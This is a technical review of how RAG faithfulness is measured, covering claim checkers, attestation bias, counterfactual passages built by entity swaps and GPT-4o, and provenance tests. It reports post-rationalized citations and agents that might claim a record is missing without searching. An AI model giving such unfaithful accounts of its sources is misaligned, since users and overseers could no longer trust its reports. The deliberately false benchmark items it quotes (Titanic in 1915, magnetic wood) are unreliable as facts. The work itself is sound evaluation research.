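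Laban and colleagues tried adding the contradiction score to their trained version, and it made little difference. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0% with their best NLI model and rose by 1.0 and 0.4 points with two others. But each of their summaries had a single source document, mostly a news article, and the checker only had to label the summary consistent or inconsistent. The contradiction score had little chance to help in that setting, so the result is weak evidence against keeping the score when passages conflict.

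### Checkers trained for documents

Later researchers trained models to compare claims with documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) is an influential early example. The best version in the original paper, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. It labels each claim as supported or unsupported. The developers dropped the contradiction label because contradictions were rare in their test data. They kept the maximum rule across documents, so a claim passes if any one document supports it. On the two leaflets, a perfect checker of this kind would pass both dates.

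MiniCheck's developers had too few real errors to train on, so they used GPT-4 to make about 14,000 examples in two ways:

- Starting from a claim, they split it into single facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others with a sentence missing. A document missing a necessary sentence no longer supports the claim.
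- Starting from a real document, they cut it into three parts and had GPT-4 summarize each part in a sentence. They then removed sentences from the part one at a time and checked which facts in the summary still had support. They also checked each summary against the other two parts.

They added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing NLI dataset for two of their three models. The method is useful for studying conflict because it pairs the same claim with a document that supports it and one that doesn't, so a model can't learn the right verdict by remembering whether the claim is true. However, the method removes support by leaving sentences out of the synthetic documents. It never replaces a fact with a false one, as the altered leaflet does.

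Vectara, a company that builds RAG systems, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 that uses a checker called HHEM. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe the leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Language models summarize short articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, and HHEM estimates the share of each model's summaries that contain hallucinations. The open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but says that the data included RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with human labels.

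Tamber and colleagues found that HHEM had an average balanced accuracy of 67.1% over four datasets when it checked summaries claim by claim. Some larger models did better and others did worse, but none of the methods they compared averaged above 78%. They then proposed FaithJudge, which improves a general-purpose LLM judge's grading of a summary by giving it other models' summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people. On FaithBench, a set of 75 articles chosen because earlier checkers disagreed about their summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% with these examples, compared with 68.8% at best without them.

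Because FaithJudge relies on annotated examples, it can compare many models on a fixed set of articles but can't check an answer based on a newly retrieved passage that no one has annotated. It also makes errors when a summary draws on outside knowledge. FaithBench's annotators labelled a summary "benign" if it contained information that was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. FaithJudge classified 50 of 84 such summaries as consistent, though all 84 should fail under the strict definition of faithfulness. The judge may have accepted the additions because they matched its own world knowledge. However, the annotators often disagreed about this category, and Tamber and colleagues left it out of the 84.0% figure.

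FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker, also explains its verdicts. To train it, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label existing document-claim pairs and write an explanation for each. They discarded examples where the label was wrong or the explanation did not make the right label more likely, and filtered the rest for variety. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over 12 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced. However, an explanation based on outside knowledge would receive the same explanation reward as one based on the document, provided that both led to the right label.

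*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that many checkers read each answer sentence alone. In "The *Titanic* hit an iceberg. It sank in 1915", the second sentence doesn't identify what sank. ContextCheck reads the preceding sentences of the answer along with the document. On 14 standard datasets of single sentences, its average macro F1 (a score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims) was 73.5, against 72.8 for the best earlier checker of about its size. That difference is too small to suggest much progress on ordinary sentences, but ContextCheck gained more than 10 points on three datasets where the earlier sentences matter.

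### What the test sets leave out

None of these results comes from a test built around false documents. The original version of LLM-AggreFact combines ten datasets, with documents from Wikipedia, interviews, news and other web text. Language models wrote nearly all its claims, and its developers excluded datasets in which someone had inserted errors into the claims. Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench use ordinary articles. Some of these documents must contain mistakes, but no one added them to contradict what a checker knows.

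A checker could do well on such data without reading the documents carefully. If the documents are accurate, a checker that ignores them and passes every true claim will pass every supported claim and reject every false one. Its only mistakes will be passing true claims that the documents don't support, like those in FaithBench's benign summaries. Given the unaltered leaflet, it would grade both *Titanic* dates correctly. Given the altered one, it would pass 1912 and reject 1915, getting both wrong. High accuracy on accurate documents therefore doesn't rule out that a checker relies partly on memory.

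### Attestation bias

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that language models performing NLI tend to call a hypothesis entailed because they remember it, regardless of the premise. They named this tendency attestation bias and tested for it in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, giving each model four worked examples in the prompt.

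Their main experiment used pairs of short statements about the same two things. In one pair, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They kept the hypothesis and replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one of a suitable type, such as "resided in". Living in Texas doesn't make someone a politician, so the right label is now "not entailed". They also asked each model separately whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, to find out which ones it remembered.

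The three models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly report entailment when they remembered the hypothesis as true, so they were not judging only the premise. GPT-3.5 still rejected most false entailments, but its error rate was 41.3% for remembered hypotheses and 18.8% for others.

Random replacement sometimes produces a real entailment. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new pairs were entailments and 3.8% were undecided. These pairs raise the apparent error rates, but they would explain much of the gap only if they were concentrated among the remembered hypotheses.

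Names seem to trigger the memories. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the original pairs with random well-known ones of the same type, GPT-3.5 recognized 55.3% of the true entailments, down from 92.3%. With obscure names, it recognized 66.5%. The entailments still held, since exporting tons of something entails exporting it, whoever the exporter is. This error is the opposite of the one in the main experiment. It would affect response A, because a checker that relies on memory may fail to recognize support for a statement it has never seen.

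The researchers then divided the original pairs by whether memory pointed to the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which the models remember, so memory helps. In the reverse direction it misleads, because owning a company doesn't entail having bought it, but the models remember the purchase too. On the scale below, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Memory helps | Memory misleads | Memory helps, names masked | Memory misleads, names masked |
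|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Replacing names with labels such as "location X" reduced the gap but did not close it. It also made a second bias more visible, as the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times more likely to report a false entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer in print than the hypothesis's. The attestation effect also varies with the data. On an older NLI dataset with more complex sentences, PaLM lost only 3.7 points when memory was misleading, while GPT-3.5 lost 37.1.

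Telling GPT-3.5 to treat the statements as hypothetical and ignore whether they were true barely helped. Its error rates were 39.0% and 17.6%, almost the same gap as without the instruction. LLaMA and PaLM had not been trained to follow instructions or please users, which suggests that the bias comes from pretraining. In a smaller test, GPT-4 also performed substantially worse when memory was misleading.

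### Whether newer models have the same bias

The models in that study are now very old, but later papers by some of the same researchers still treat the bias as a problem. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a method that uses this bias. The method has a language model rewrite the premise into several versions that the model remembers as true, tests each for entailment, and combines the answers.

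Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, try to reduce the bias instead, citing recent work in which it still caused errors in NLI. They generate counterfactual reasoning examples and train models further on them. They measure the effect on NLI datasets altered so that relying on memory leads to the wrong label.

Research on formal logic is more divided. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies in which models accepted believable conclusions as valid whether or not they followed from the premises, as people often do. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports instead that models handled logical form well but struggled to judge plausibility.

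*JustLogic* (2025) tests models on deductive arguments, including some with plainly false conclusions such as "It is not true that Japan is in Asia." It found that the factual truth of a conclusion had no consistent effect on accuracy. Its prompts told models to ignore prior knowledge and included examples in which the correct answer did not match the facts. These prompts may explain why its result differs from that of McKenna and colleagues, whose instruction had little effect on GPT-3.5. *JustLogic* attributes its result partly to how well a model has learned to follow such instructions.

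The nearest evidence for stronger models comes from medicine. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, took the abstracts of 250 cancer trials and reversed the main result in each. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 then classified each trial as having met its main goal or not. They followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. Adding the real paper's identifier, which might cue a model's prior knowledge of the true result, lowered that rate by at most about one percentage point.

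This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The models had probably memorized few of the results. Given only the identifier, they were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing "positive". The abstracts also stated the false outcome explicitly. A random premise doesn't state the answer, so the model has to detect that support is missing, which may be harder when the hypothesis matches what it learned in training.

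No one appears to have published a random-premise test of a leading model from 2026, or of HHEM, FaithLens or ContextCheck. Users of these checkers could run one by pairing well-known and obscure facts with unrelated passages. Every "supported" verdict would be an error, and comparing the error rates for the two kinds of fact would show how much the checker depends on memory.

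## How counterfactual test passages are made and checked

Researchers make false passages in three main ways. They replace the answer in a real document with another name or date, edit a description of a fact from a database, or ask a language model to write new text that supports a false answer. All three methods can produce faulty passages, which can make a faithful model look unfaithful or the reverse.

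### Why researchers use false passages

A false passage helps show whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory, and supplying the passage directly keeps the retriever's mistakes out of the result. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested models this way in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, giving each one either the correct document or an altered copy.

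*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that roughly 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. A tester who relies on conflicts found this way can't choose what they are about and may not know which side is right, but editing a passage solves both problems.

### Swapping the answer entity

Longpre and colleagues start with a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a passage $c$ that contains the answer. A program replaces every mention of $a$ with a substitute $a'$, which produces a new passage $c'$ and a new correct answer:

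$$(q, a, c) \rightarrow (q, a', c')$$

One question asks who the United States fought in World War I. The passage says that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", so a faithful model should answer "Taiwan".

The program uses a named-entity recognizer to find answers it can swap. This software locates names, dates and numbers in text and labels their type. The program keeps a question only if the answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. The tester then chooses a rule for picking the substitute. Longpre and colleagues illustrate four rules with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage that names Saint Peter as the guard. They also had people grade 80 to 100 examples of each kind. The graders judged whether the substitute fit grammatically and marked the words in the passage that answered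 the question.

| Rule for the substitute | Replaces "Saint Peter" with | Fits the sentence | Graders marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, with a chosen level of popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Same type, drawn at random from the dataset's answers | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| A different type | the United Nations | 16% | Not measured |

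The first rule creates no conflict, so it shows how much a harmless change of wording affects a model. The last rule produces deliberate nonsense to test whether a model will repeat an obvious error. The random same-type swap is the usual way to create a conflict. Graders missed the intended answer in 18% of those passages, compared with 9% of the originals, so a model can score below 100% without relying on memory.

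Choosing substitute answers at random produces some very strange passages. In one, the name of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken". The model replied "the oiled bird", which matches neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such replies to passages with random substitutes, and 19 were inventions like this one. They suggest that implausible substitutes are one cause.

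A substitute answer can be false but still plausible. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which swapped the reference answers given to LLM judges, replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either "Joyce John II", drawn at random, or Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, proposed by GPT-5. The evidence on how much the choice of substitute matters is mixed. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared random substitutes with answers that would be valid under another reading of the question. The two had similar effects on one dataset, but on another the model adopted the valid alternatives more often.

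Replacing the whole passage is even cruder. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes an early control that paired a question about one entity with a passage about another. Three models answered with the passage's entity 68%, 36% and 34% of the time. When the question and passage concerned the same entity, the rates rose to 90%, 74% and 59%, so much of the apparent failure to follow the passage came from the mismatch.

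The swapped version of Natural Questions, known as NQ-Swap, is still a standard test. Results under that name may not cover the same items, however, since *CoCoA* (2025) uses 4,000 of them and *FIDES* reports 8,000. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) presents each NQ-Swap question in four ways:

- With no passage, which gives the model's closed-book answer.
- With the original passage, which usually agrees with that answer.
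- With the swapped passage, which creates the conflict.
- With the original passage from the next question, which shows how the model reacts to irrelevant text.

### Editing a fact from a knowledge graph

Entity swapping needs an existing question and document. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, instead built a test called ConFiQA from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). They collected 30,295 triples about 5,042 entities, and made items from them in three steps:

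1. GPT-4 writes a description of Kyiv, about 100 words long, that includes the true fact.
2. A program replaces the tail with another entity of the same type, so that the passage places Kyiv in "the northwestern part of the continent of South America".
3. GPT-4 turns the triple into a question, "What continent is Kyiv located in?", to which the faithful answer is now South America.

They had GPT-4 describe the true fact first because a model asked to write about the false one might ignore or contradict it.

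ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 items each. Each item in the single-hop part, called QA, has one changed fact and a question directly about it, as in the Kyiv item. Questions in the other two parts require a chain of two, three or four facts.

In the multi-hop part, called MR, only one fact in the chain is false. One question asks for the currency of the country where the film *Gully Boy* originated. The true chain runs from the film to India to the Indian rupee. The altered passage says the film is American, and the rest of the chain follows from that change, so the faithful answer is the US dollar. A model could take "American" from the passage and recall the currency from memory, so the correct answer doesn't prove that it took the second half of the chain from the passage.

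In the multi-conflict (MC) part, every fact in the chain is false. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country. "Charles III" suggests that it used memory for both steps, and "Željko Komšić" suggests that it used the passage for both. A tester who looks only for these two answers would miss a third, the name of the real US president, which suggests that the model took Moore's nationality from the passage and the president from memory.

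### Having a model write the passage

Ming and colleagues used a language model to write or rewrite the passages in *FaithEval*. They aimed for text that reads smoothly and supports exactly one new answer. If $c'$ is the new passage and $a'$ is the new answer, it has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{if: } c' \models a' \qquad\qquad \text{only if: } c' \not\models b \text{ for every other answer } b$$

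An altered *Titanic* leaflet that gives 1915 only as a common mistake fails the "if" condition, because it doesn't support 1915. A leaflet that states 1915 in one paragraph but mentions "the 1912 disaster" in another fails the "only if" condition. A model that answered 1912 might have read it in the leaflet.

The construction has four stages:

1. **Context generation.** GPT-4o writes the new passage and explains how it meets the requirements. Asking for the explanation improved the passages.
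2. **Task construction.** The researchers combine the passage with the question and an instruction to answer only from the context.
3. **Automatic checking.** A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the passage meets both conditions, and the researchers discard it if it doesn't. In a preliminary study, the smaller model agreed with GPT-4o's judgements more than 95% of the time.
4. **Human checking.** Three paid workers judge each item, and the majority decides. The counterfactual task uses a text-matching program here instead.

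The stages produce three tasks, which need different kinds of passage:

| Task | What GPT-4o does | Final check | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Removes the evidence for the answer from an existing passage | Human majority | 2,400 |
| Inconsistent | Rewrites an existing passage to support a new answer, and the researchers join it to the original | Human majority | 1,500 |
| Counterfactual | Writes several paragraphs in support of a false answer to a science question | Text matching | 1,000 |

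The conditions apply differently to each task. An unanswerable passage should support no answer. In the inconsistent task, the new passage must support only the new answer before the researchers join it to the original, because the combined text is meant to support two answers.

The counterfactual task starts from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random, and GPT-4o wrote a passage supporting it. One question asked why a tree branch floats on water, and they picked "Wood is magnetic" instead of the correct answer, "Wood is buoyant". GPT-4o then wrote about natural philosophers who saw wood drawn to lodestones and Scandinavian shipbuilders who used magnetized wood. It also had to include paragraphs not directly relevant to the answer and avoid mentioning the other options.

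A passage written by GPT-4o can include a history and some evidence for a false claim, which a one-word swap can't. But this method also changes more than the answer, so if a model follows GPT-4o's passage and rejects a swapped one, the reason could be the added evidence, the smoother prose or the greater length.

### What text matching can and cannot guarantee

In the main description of *FaithEval*, a counterfactual passage meets the text-matching check if it contains all the words of the false answer. Ming and colleagues chose this rule after small trials in which it agreed almost perfectly with human judgements. However, a passage can contain all the words without asserting the answer. For example, if the false answer is "wood is magnetic", the sentence "People once thought wood was magnetic, but it is not" would pass because it contains all three words.

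It also can't check whether the passage answers the question. The tree-branch passage clearly presents wood as magnetic but only weakly links magnetism to floating. It says that shipbuilders believed magnetized wood helped with "navigation and stability at sea" and that magnetism adds "intrigue" to why a branch may stay afloat. A careful reader could accept every sentence and still deny that magnetism explains floating. "Wood is magnetic" is the best choice mainly because the passage supports no other option.

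Matching also does not check the "only if" condition, so a passage that described wood as both magnetic and buoyant would pass. The judge in the third stage should catch such cases, but no one reviewed every counterfactual item by hand.

An appendix gives a stricter rule, which requires the whole answer phrase to appear in the passage, and reports that 68.9% of passages passed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the main text, which says that about 1,000 items remained after filtering. The appendix also reports separate results for the passages that passed, so the main results probably include the others. The stricter rule can also reject good passages. For example, the published tree-branch passage refers to wood's "magnetic nature" but never contains the phrase "wood is magnetic".

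Better evidence that most of the passages work is that people answered 95% of a held-out subset correctly from the context, so the intended answer was usually clear to a reader. The large drop in models' accuracy on counterfactual passages also remained when the researchers used only passages that passed the stricter rule. A few faulty items would matter more in a comparison between two models with similar scores.

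### Traces of the true answer

Replacing the true answer in a passage can leave other signs of it behind. ConFiQA's program also replaces aliases and other forms of a name, but it misses some. In one altered passage, Dan Romer replaces John Williams as the composer of the score for *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, but the next sentence still praises "Williams' music". A model that answers "John Williams" is counted as relying on its memory instead of the passage, even though the answer could have come from the passage.

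The program also replaced too much in the *Gully Boy* passage, which contains the words "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". The program probably treated "in" as an alias for India, whose country code is IN. The passage still describes a Hindi-language film set in Mumbai, so India is a reasonable guess for the country of origin.

Setiawan's 2026 benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has stricter checks. Its program replaces every mention of the answer and its listed aliases, then searches the passage for the original answer. If no clean swap is possible, it leaves the question out of the misleading condition. None of the 532 accepted passages still contained the main form of the original answer. In a sample of 200, 87% of the swaps were fluent or borderline.

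A search for the original answer misses indirect clues. In one item, Setiawan's program replaces the singer Tami Lynn with the actress Anne Archer, but the passage still says that Archer was born in New Orleans in 1942, as Lynn was. A search for "1912" would also not find a sentence saying that the *Titanic* sank two years before World War I began. To remove such clues, a person or a capable model has to read the whole passage and work out what it implies.

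Strict checks also limit which questions can be used. Only 202 of 500 Natural Questions items (40.4%) and 330 of 500 items from HotpotQA (66.0%), whose questions often require two documents, allowed a clean swap. The items that passed mostly have short answers such as names, dates and numbers. A model may behave differently on questions about causes or procedures, whose answers a program can't replace with a single word.

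### Entity swapping at scale in 2026

Entity swapping remains popular because it takes little time or computing power. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) made 99,094 altered items in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer. They intend the set both for training models to follow their context and for testing them. An AI agent did most of the project under human supervision, including the code and the first draft of the paper.

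One program draws on two question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and a bank of 76,953 names, dates and other entities from Wikipedia text. It matches each answer to an entity in the passage, picks a random substitute of the same type and similar length, and replaces every occurrence of the original. It then discards the result if, for example, the substitute was already in the original passage or the original entity appeared more than ten times. Of the 174,640 starting questions, 56.7% produced a usable item. Among the rejected questions, 64% failed because the answer did not match any named entity.

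The quality check is much weaker than its 100% pass rate suggests. It covered 200 items from SQuAD and tested only whether the substitute was present, the original was gone, the text had changed, and the length was reasonable. The program had already enforced some of these requirements when it made the items. The check did not test whether the passage made sense. In one TriviaQA item, the program moves the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois" and renames a baseball team the Amritsar White Sox.

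Another TriviaQA example may be a failed swap. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the intended answer changes from the Maldives to Sri Lanka. But the altered passage, as printed in the paper, still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. Unless this is a misprint, a model trained on the item would learn to give an answer that its context contradicts. The audit sampled only SQuAD, so it would not have found this example.

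Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't update pronouns or shortened names, and propose using an NLI model to find passages that contradict themselves. *FIDES* shows a more careful approach for smaller sets, in which GPT-4 rewrites only the words that contain the answer, and people check that the new answer has the right type and reads plausibly.

### Checking what the model knew beforehand

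A false passage creates no conflict when the model has no prior belief about the answer. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* found that in such cases models adopted the passage's answer at or near the maximum rate. These questions raise a model's score without testing how it responds to conflict.

The effect can reverse a comparison. Suppose that two models follow a false passage on 60% of the questions they can answer from memory and on 100% of the others. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, its overall score is

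$$0.6k + (1 - k)$$

A model that can correctly answer 74% of the questions from memory would score 70% for faithfulness, and one that can answer 49% would score 80%. The second model appears more faithful only because it can answer fewer questions from memory.

The remedy is to select questions separately for each model, as Xu and colleagues advise, using its closed-book answers. Testers often keep only the questions a model answers correctly. This is simpler, but it excludes wrong answers the model holds firmly, which a passage could also contradict. However, *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that a model that doesn't know the original answer may already hold the altered one. For example, the altered leaflet doesn't contradict a model that believes the *Titanic* sank in 1915.

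The datasets differ greatly on this point:

- Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. This shows that it could answer with the passage's help, not that it knew the answer without it. They had trained their models on Natural Questions, so memory is a safer assumption for questions from the training set than for new ones.
- Bi and colleagues chose entities from heavily visited Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that models would remember facts about them. Popularity makes this likely but doesn't confirm it for any particular fact.
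- Ming and colleagues gave models the counterfactual task's questions without a passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% correctly, so nearly all its items involved a real conflict, but weaker models knew less. The inconsistent task is different, because many of its questions, such as "Who delayed a nationwide switch?", make little sense without a document.
- *FIDES* filters its PopQA and TriviaQA items for questions on which models have strong prior knowledge.
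- Ju and colleagues rely on the model's "likely" knowledge and have not yet tested any models on *Faithfulness-QA*.

Testers must repeat the closed-book check for every new model, preferably with several wordings of each question. Each model then has its own set of usable questions. A fair comparison between two models should use only the questions that both can answer from memory, which makes the test smaller and skews it toward familiar facts.

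## Telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory

Adherence scores and NLI checkers compare an answer with a passage, but a good match doesn't show that the answer came from the passage. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved document says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document supports the answer, but almost any model would have given the same answer without it.

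Wallat and colleagues use this example to show that a citation can be correct without being faithful. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful in their sense only if the document affected what the model wrote. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that agrees. A post-rationalized answer can match a faithful one word for word, so a tester can tell them apart only by changing the model's input or examining its internal workings.

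### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document where it stated nothing, and asked again. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. The model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

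They conclude that post-rationalization is common, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that matching words attract citations. The document that first supported the phrase apparently stayed in the prompt, so the model could have read the answer there and then added a bad citation. They also tested only one model and accept that inserting text may change how it reaches its answer.

Provenance is easier to check when an agent searches for its own documents, because software can log every document it opens. If the agent never opened the document needed to support its answer, the answer did not come from that document, even if an LLM judge finds it convincing. The log can also show whether the agent searched at all before reporting that no record exists. Opening a document is weaker evidence that the agent used it, because the agent may have ignored what it opened.

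### The memorization ratio

With an altered passage, the tester knows in advance which answer the passage supports and which one memory should supply. Bi and colleagues, following Longpre and colleagues, count both. The context-match rate $P_c$ is the share of answers that match the altered passage, and the memory-match rate $P_o$ is the share that match the original answer. The memorization ratio is

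$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_o + P_c}$$

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with altered passages. The table compares it with a second, very different model:

| | Match the context | Match memory | Match neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 25/85 = 0.29 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 5 | 83 | 5/17 = 0.29 |

The ratio leaves out the last group, so it gives the two models the same score. It also doesn't show what Model 1's 15 other answers were. They might be abstentions, misreadings, inventions or even answers from memory. If a model wrongly believes that the *Titanic* sank in 1911 and says so despite the altered leaflet, its answer matches neither 1915 nor 1912. If all 15 answers were like this, memory would account for 40 of the 100 answers instead of 25.

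This group can be very large. On the single-fact questions in ConFiQA, a test that Bi and colleagues built from Wikidata, 12.1% of GPT-4o's answers matched the context and 56.7% matched memory, for a ratio of 82.5%. On the questions where every fact in a chain was false, 1.6% matched the context and 30.3% matched memory, for a ratio of 94.8%. The ratio rose even though memory matches fell by nearly half, because context matches fell by a larger proportion. About 68% of the answers to these chain questions matched neither. In some of them, GPT-4o may have taken one step of the chain from the passage and another from memory.

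The matching rule also affects the results. Bi and colleagues do not count an answer as a context match if it also contains the original answer, so Response C to the *Titanic* question ("The leaflet gives 1915, and other sources give 1912") would count as a memory match, although it reports the leaflet accurately. A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing all three counts and sorting the "neither" group by hand or with a judge.

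### Asking the same question with different passages

A paired design asks the same question with no passage, with a true passage and with a false one, and counts the answers that change. For the *Titanic* question, the results might look like this:

| No leaflet | True leaflet | False leaflet | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1912 | 1915 | The model knows the date but follows the leaflet |
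| 1912 | 1912 | 1912 | The model answers from memory |
| Don't know | 1912 | 1915 | The leaflet supplies the date |
| 1915 | 1912 | 1915 | The model already believed the false date and follows the leaflet |

In the first row, removing the true leaflet doesn't change the answer "1912", which suggests that the leaflet didn't cause it. Changing the leaflet's date does change the answer, which suggests that the model was reading the leaflet. Both results are correct, because the leaflet and the model's memory were each enough to produce "1912". Removal tests whether the answer needed the passage, while alteration tests whether the model would follow the passage if it gave a different answer, so a study needs both tests to answer both questions.

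Some answers will also change by chance, since models often vary their output between runs. Repeating each prompt unchanged gives a baseline rate for these chance changes.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applies removal to a whole test by asking the same questions without the context. It treats the share of accuracy lost as the part of the score that depends on the context. A model that scored 90% with the context and 72% without it would lose a fifth of its accuracy. But it may have used the context for more than a fifth of its correct answers, because it may also have relied on passages that repeated what it already knew.

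Comparing probabilities can reveal effects that leave the wording of the answer unchanged. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) fixes an answer and measures how much more likely the model finds it with the context than with an empty context:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{q_t}{r_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $q_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token given the context and the earlier answer tokens, and $r_t$ is the same probability with the context empty. For a one-token answer, the gap is about 0.1 if the true leaflet raises the probability of "1912" from 0.90 to 0.99, and 6.8 if the false leaflet raises the probability of "1915" from 0.001 to 0.90. Both leaflets fully support their answers, so a small gap does not indicate poor support.

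The same method removes one chunk of the context at a time and records the largest drop in probability. This can show which chunk mattered, but if two chunks give the date, removing either one may have little effect. To partly account for claims that rest on several passages, the method also records the average drop and the average of the two largest drops.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

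*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by removing the evidence it cites. In this Fact-Ablated Evaluation, the model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences, labels the claim as supported or refuted, and cites the sentences that justify the label. The tester deletes those sentences and asks again, four times in all. Once the evidence is gone, the model should change its label to "not enough information".

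If $a_r$ is the model's accuracy after $r$ deletions, measured against the original label, the two simplest scores are

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad \text{end-state retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}$$

The second name is confusing, since a higher score means that the model retained less of its accuracy. A third score averages accuracy over all four rounds. The results below, in percent, are for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles:

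| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

Deng and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Three of the four off-the-shelf models lost more than half of their accuracy after one supporting sentence was deleted. The remaining accuracy may not have come from memory either, because a document may contain a second supporting sentence that the model can properly cite. The researchers note that evidence labels in such datasets are often incomplete.

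The fine-tuned models are more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the highest initial accuracy in the table, but the model kept 89% of that accuracy after four deletions. This may be partly because the researchers left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the training never rewarded abstaining. Even then, the model gave the original label about 86% of the time, far more often than a coin flip would. Memory probably helped, along with any hints in the wording of the claims. The last model in the table was trained on each claim both with and without its evidence, and learned to abstain when the evidence was missing. Its initial accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary fine-tuned model's, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two.

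### Imaginary entities as a baseline

When a model fails to follow a false passage, it may have preferred its memory, or it may simply have misread the text. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separate these explanations with entities that don't exist. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three versions of each:

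- **Supported:** the passage says that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, and the question asks what she fought for.
- **Contradicting:** the passage says that she fought for immigrants' rights, and the question stays the same.
- **Imaginary:** the passage says that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the question asks what the Zogloxians fought for.

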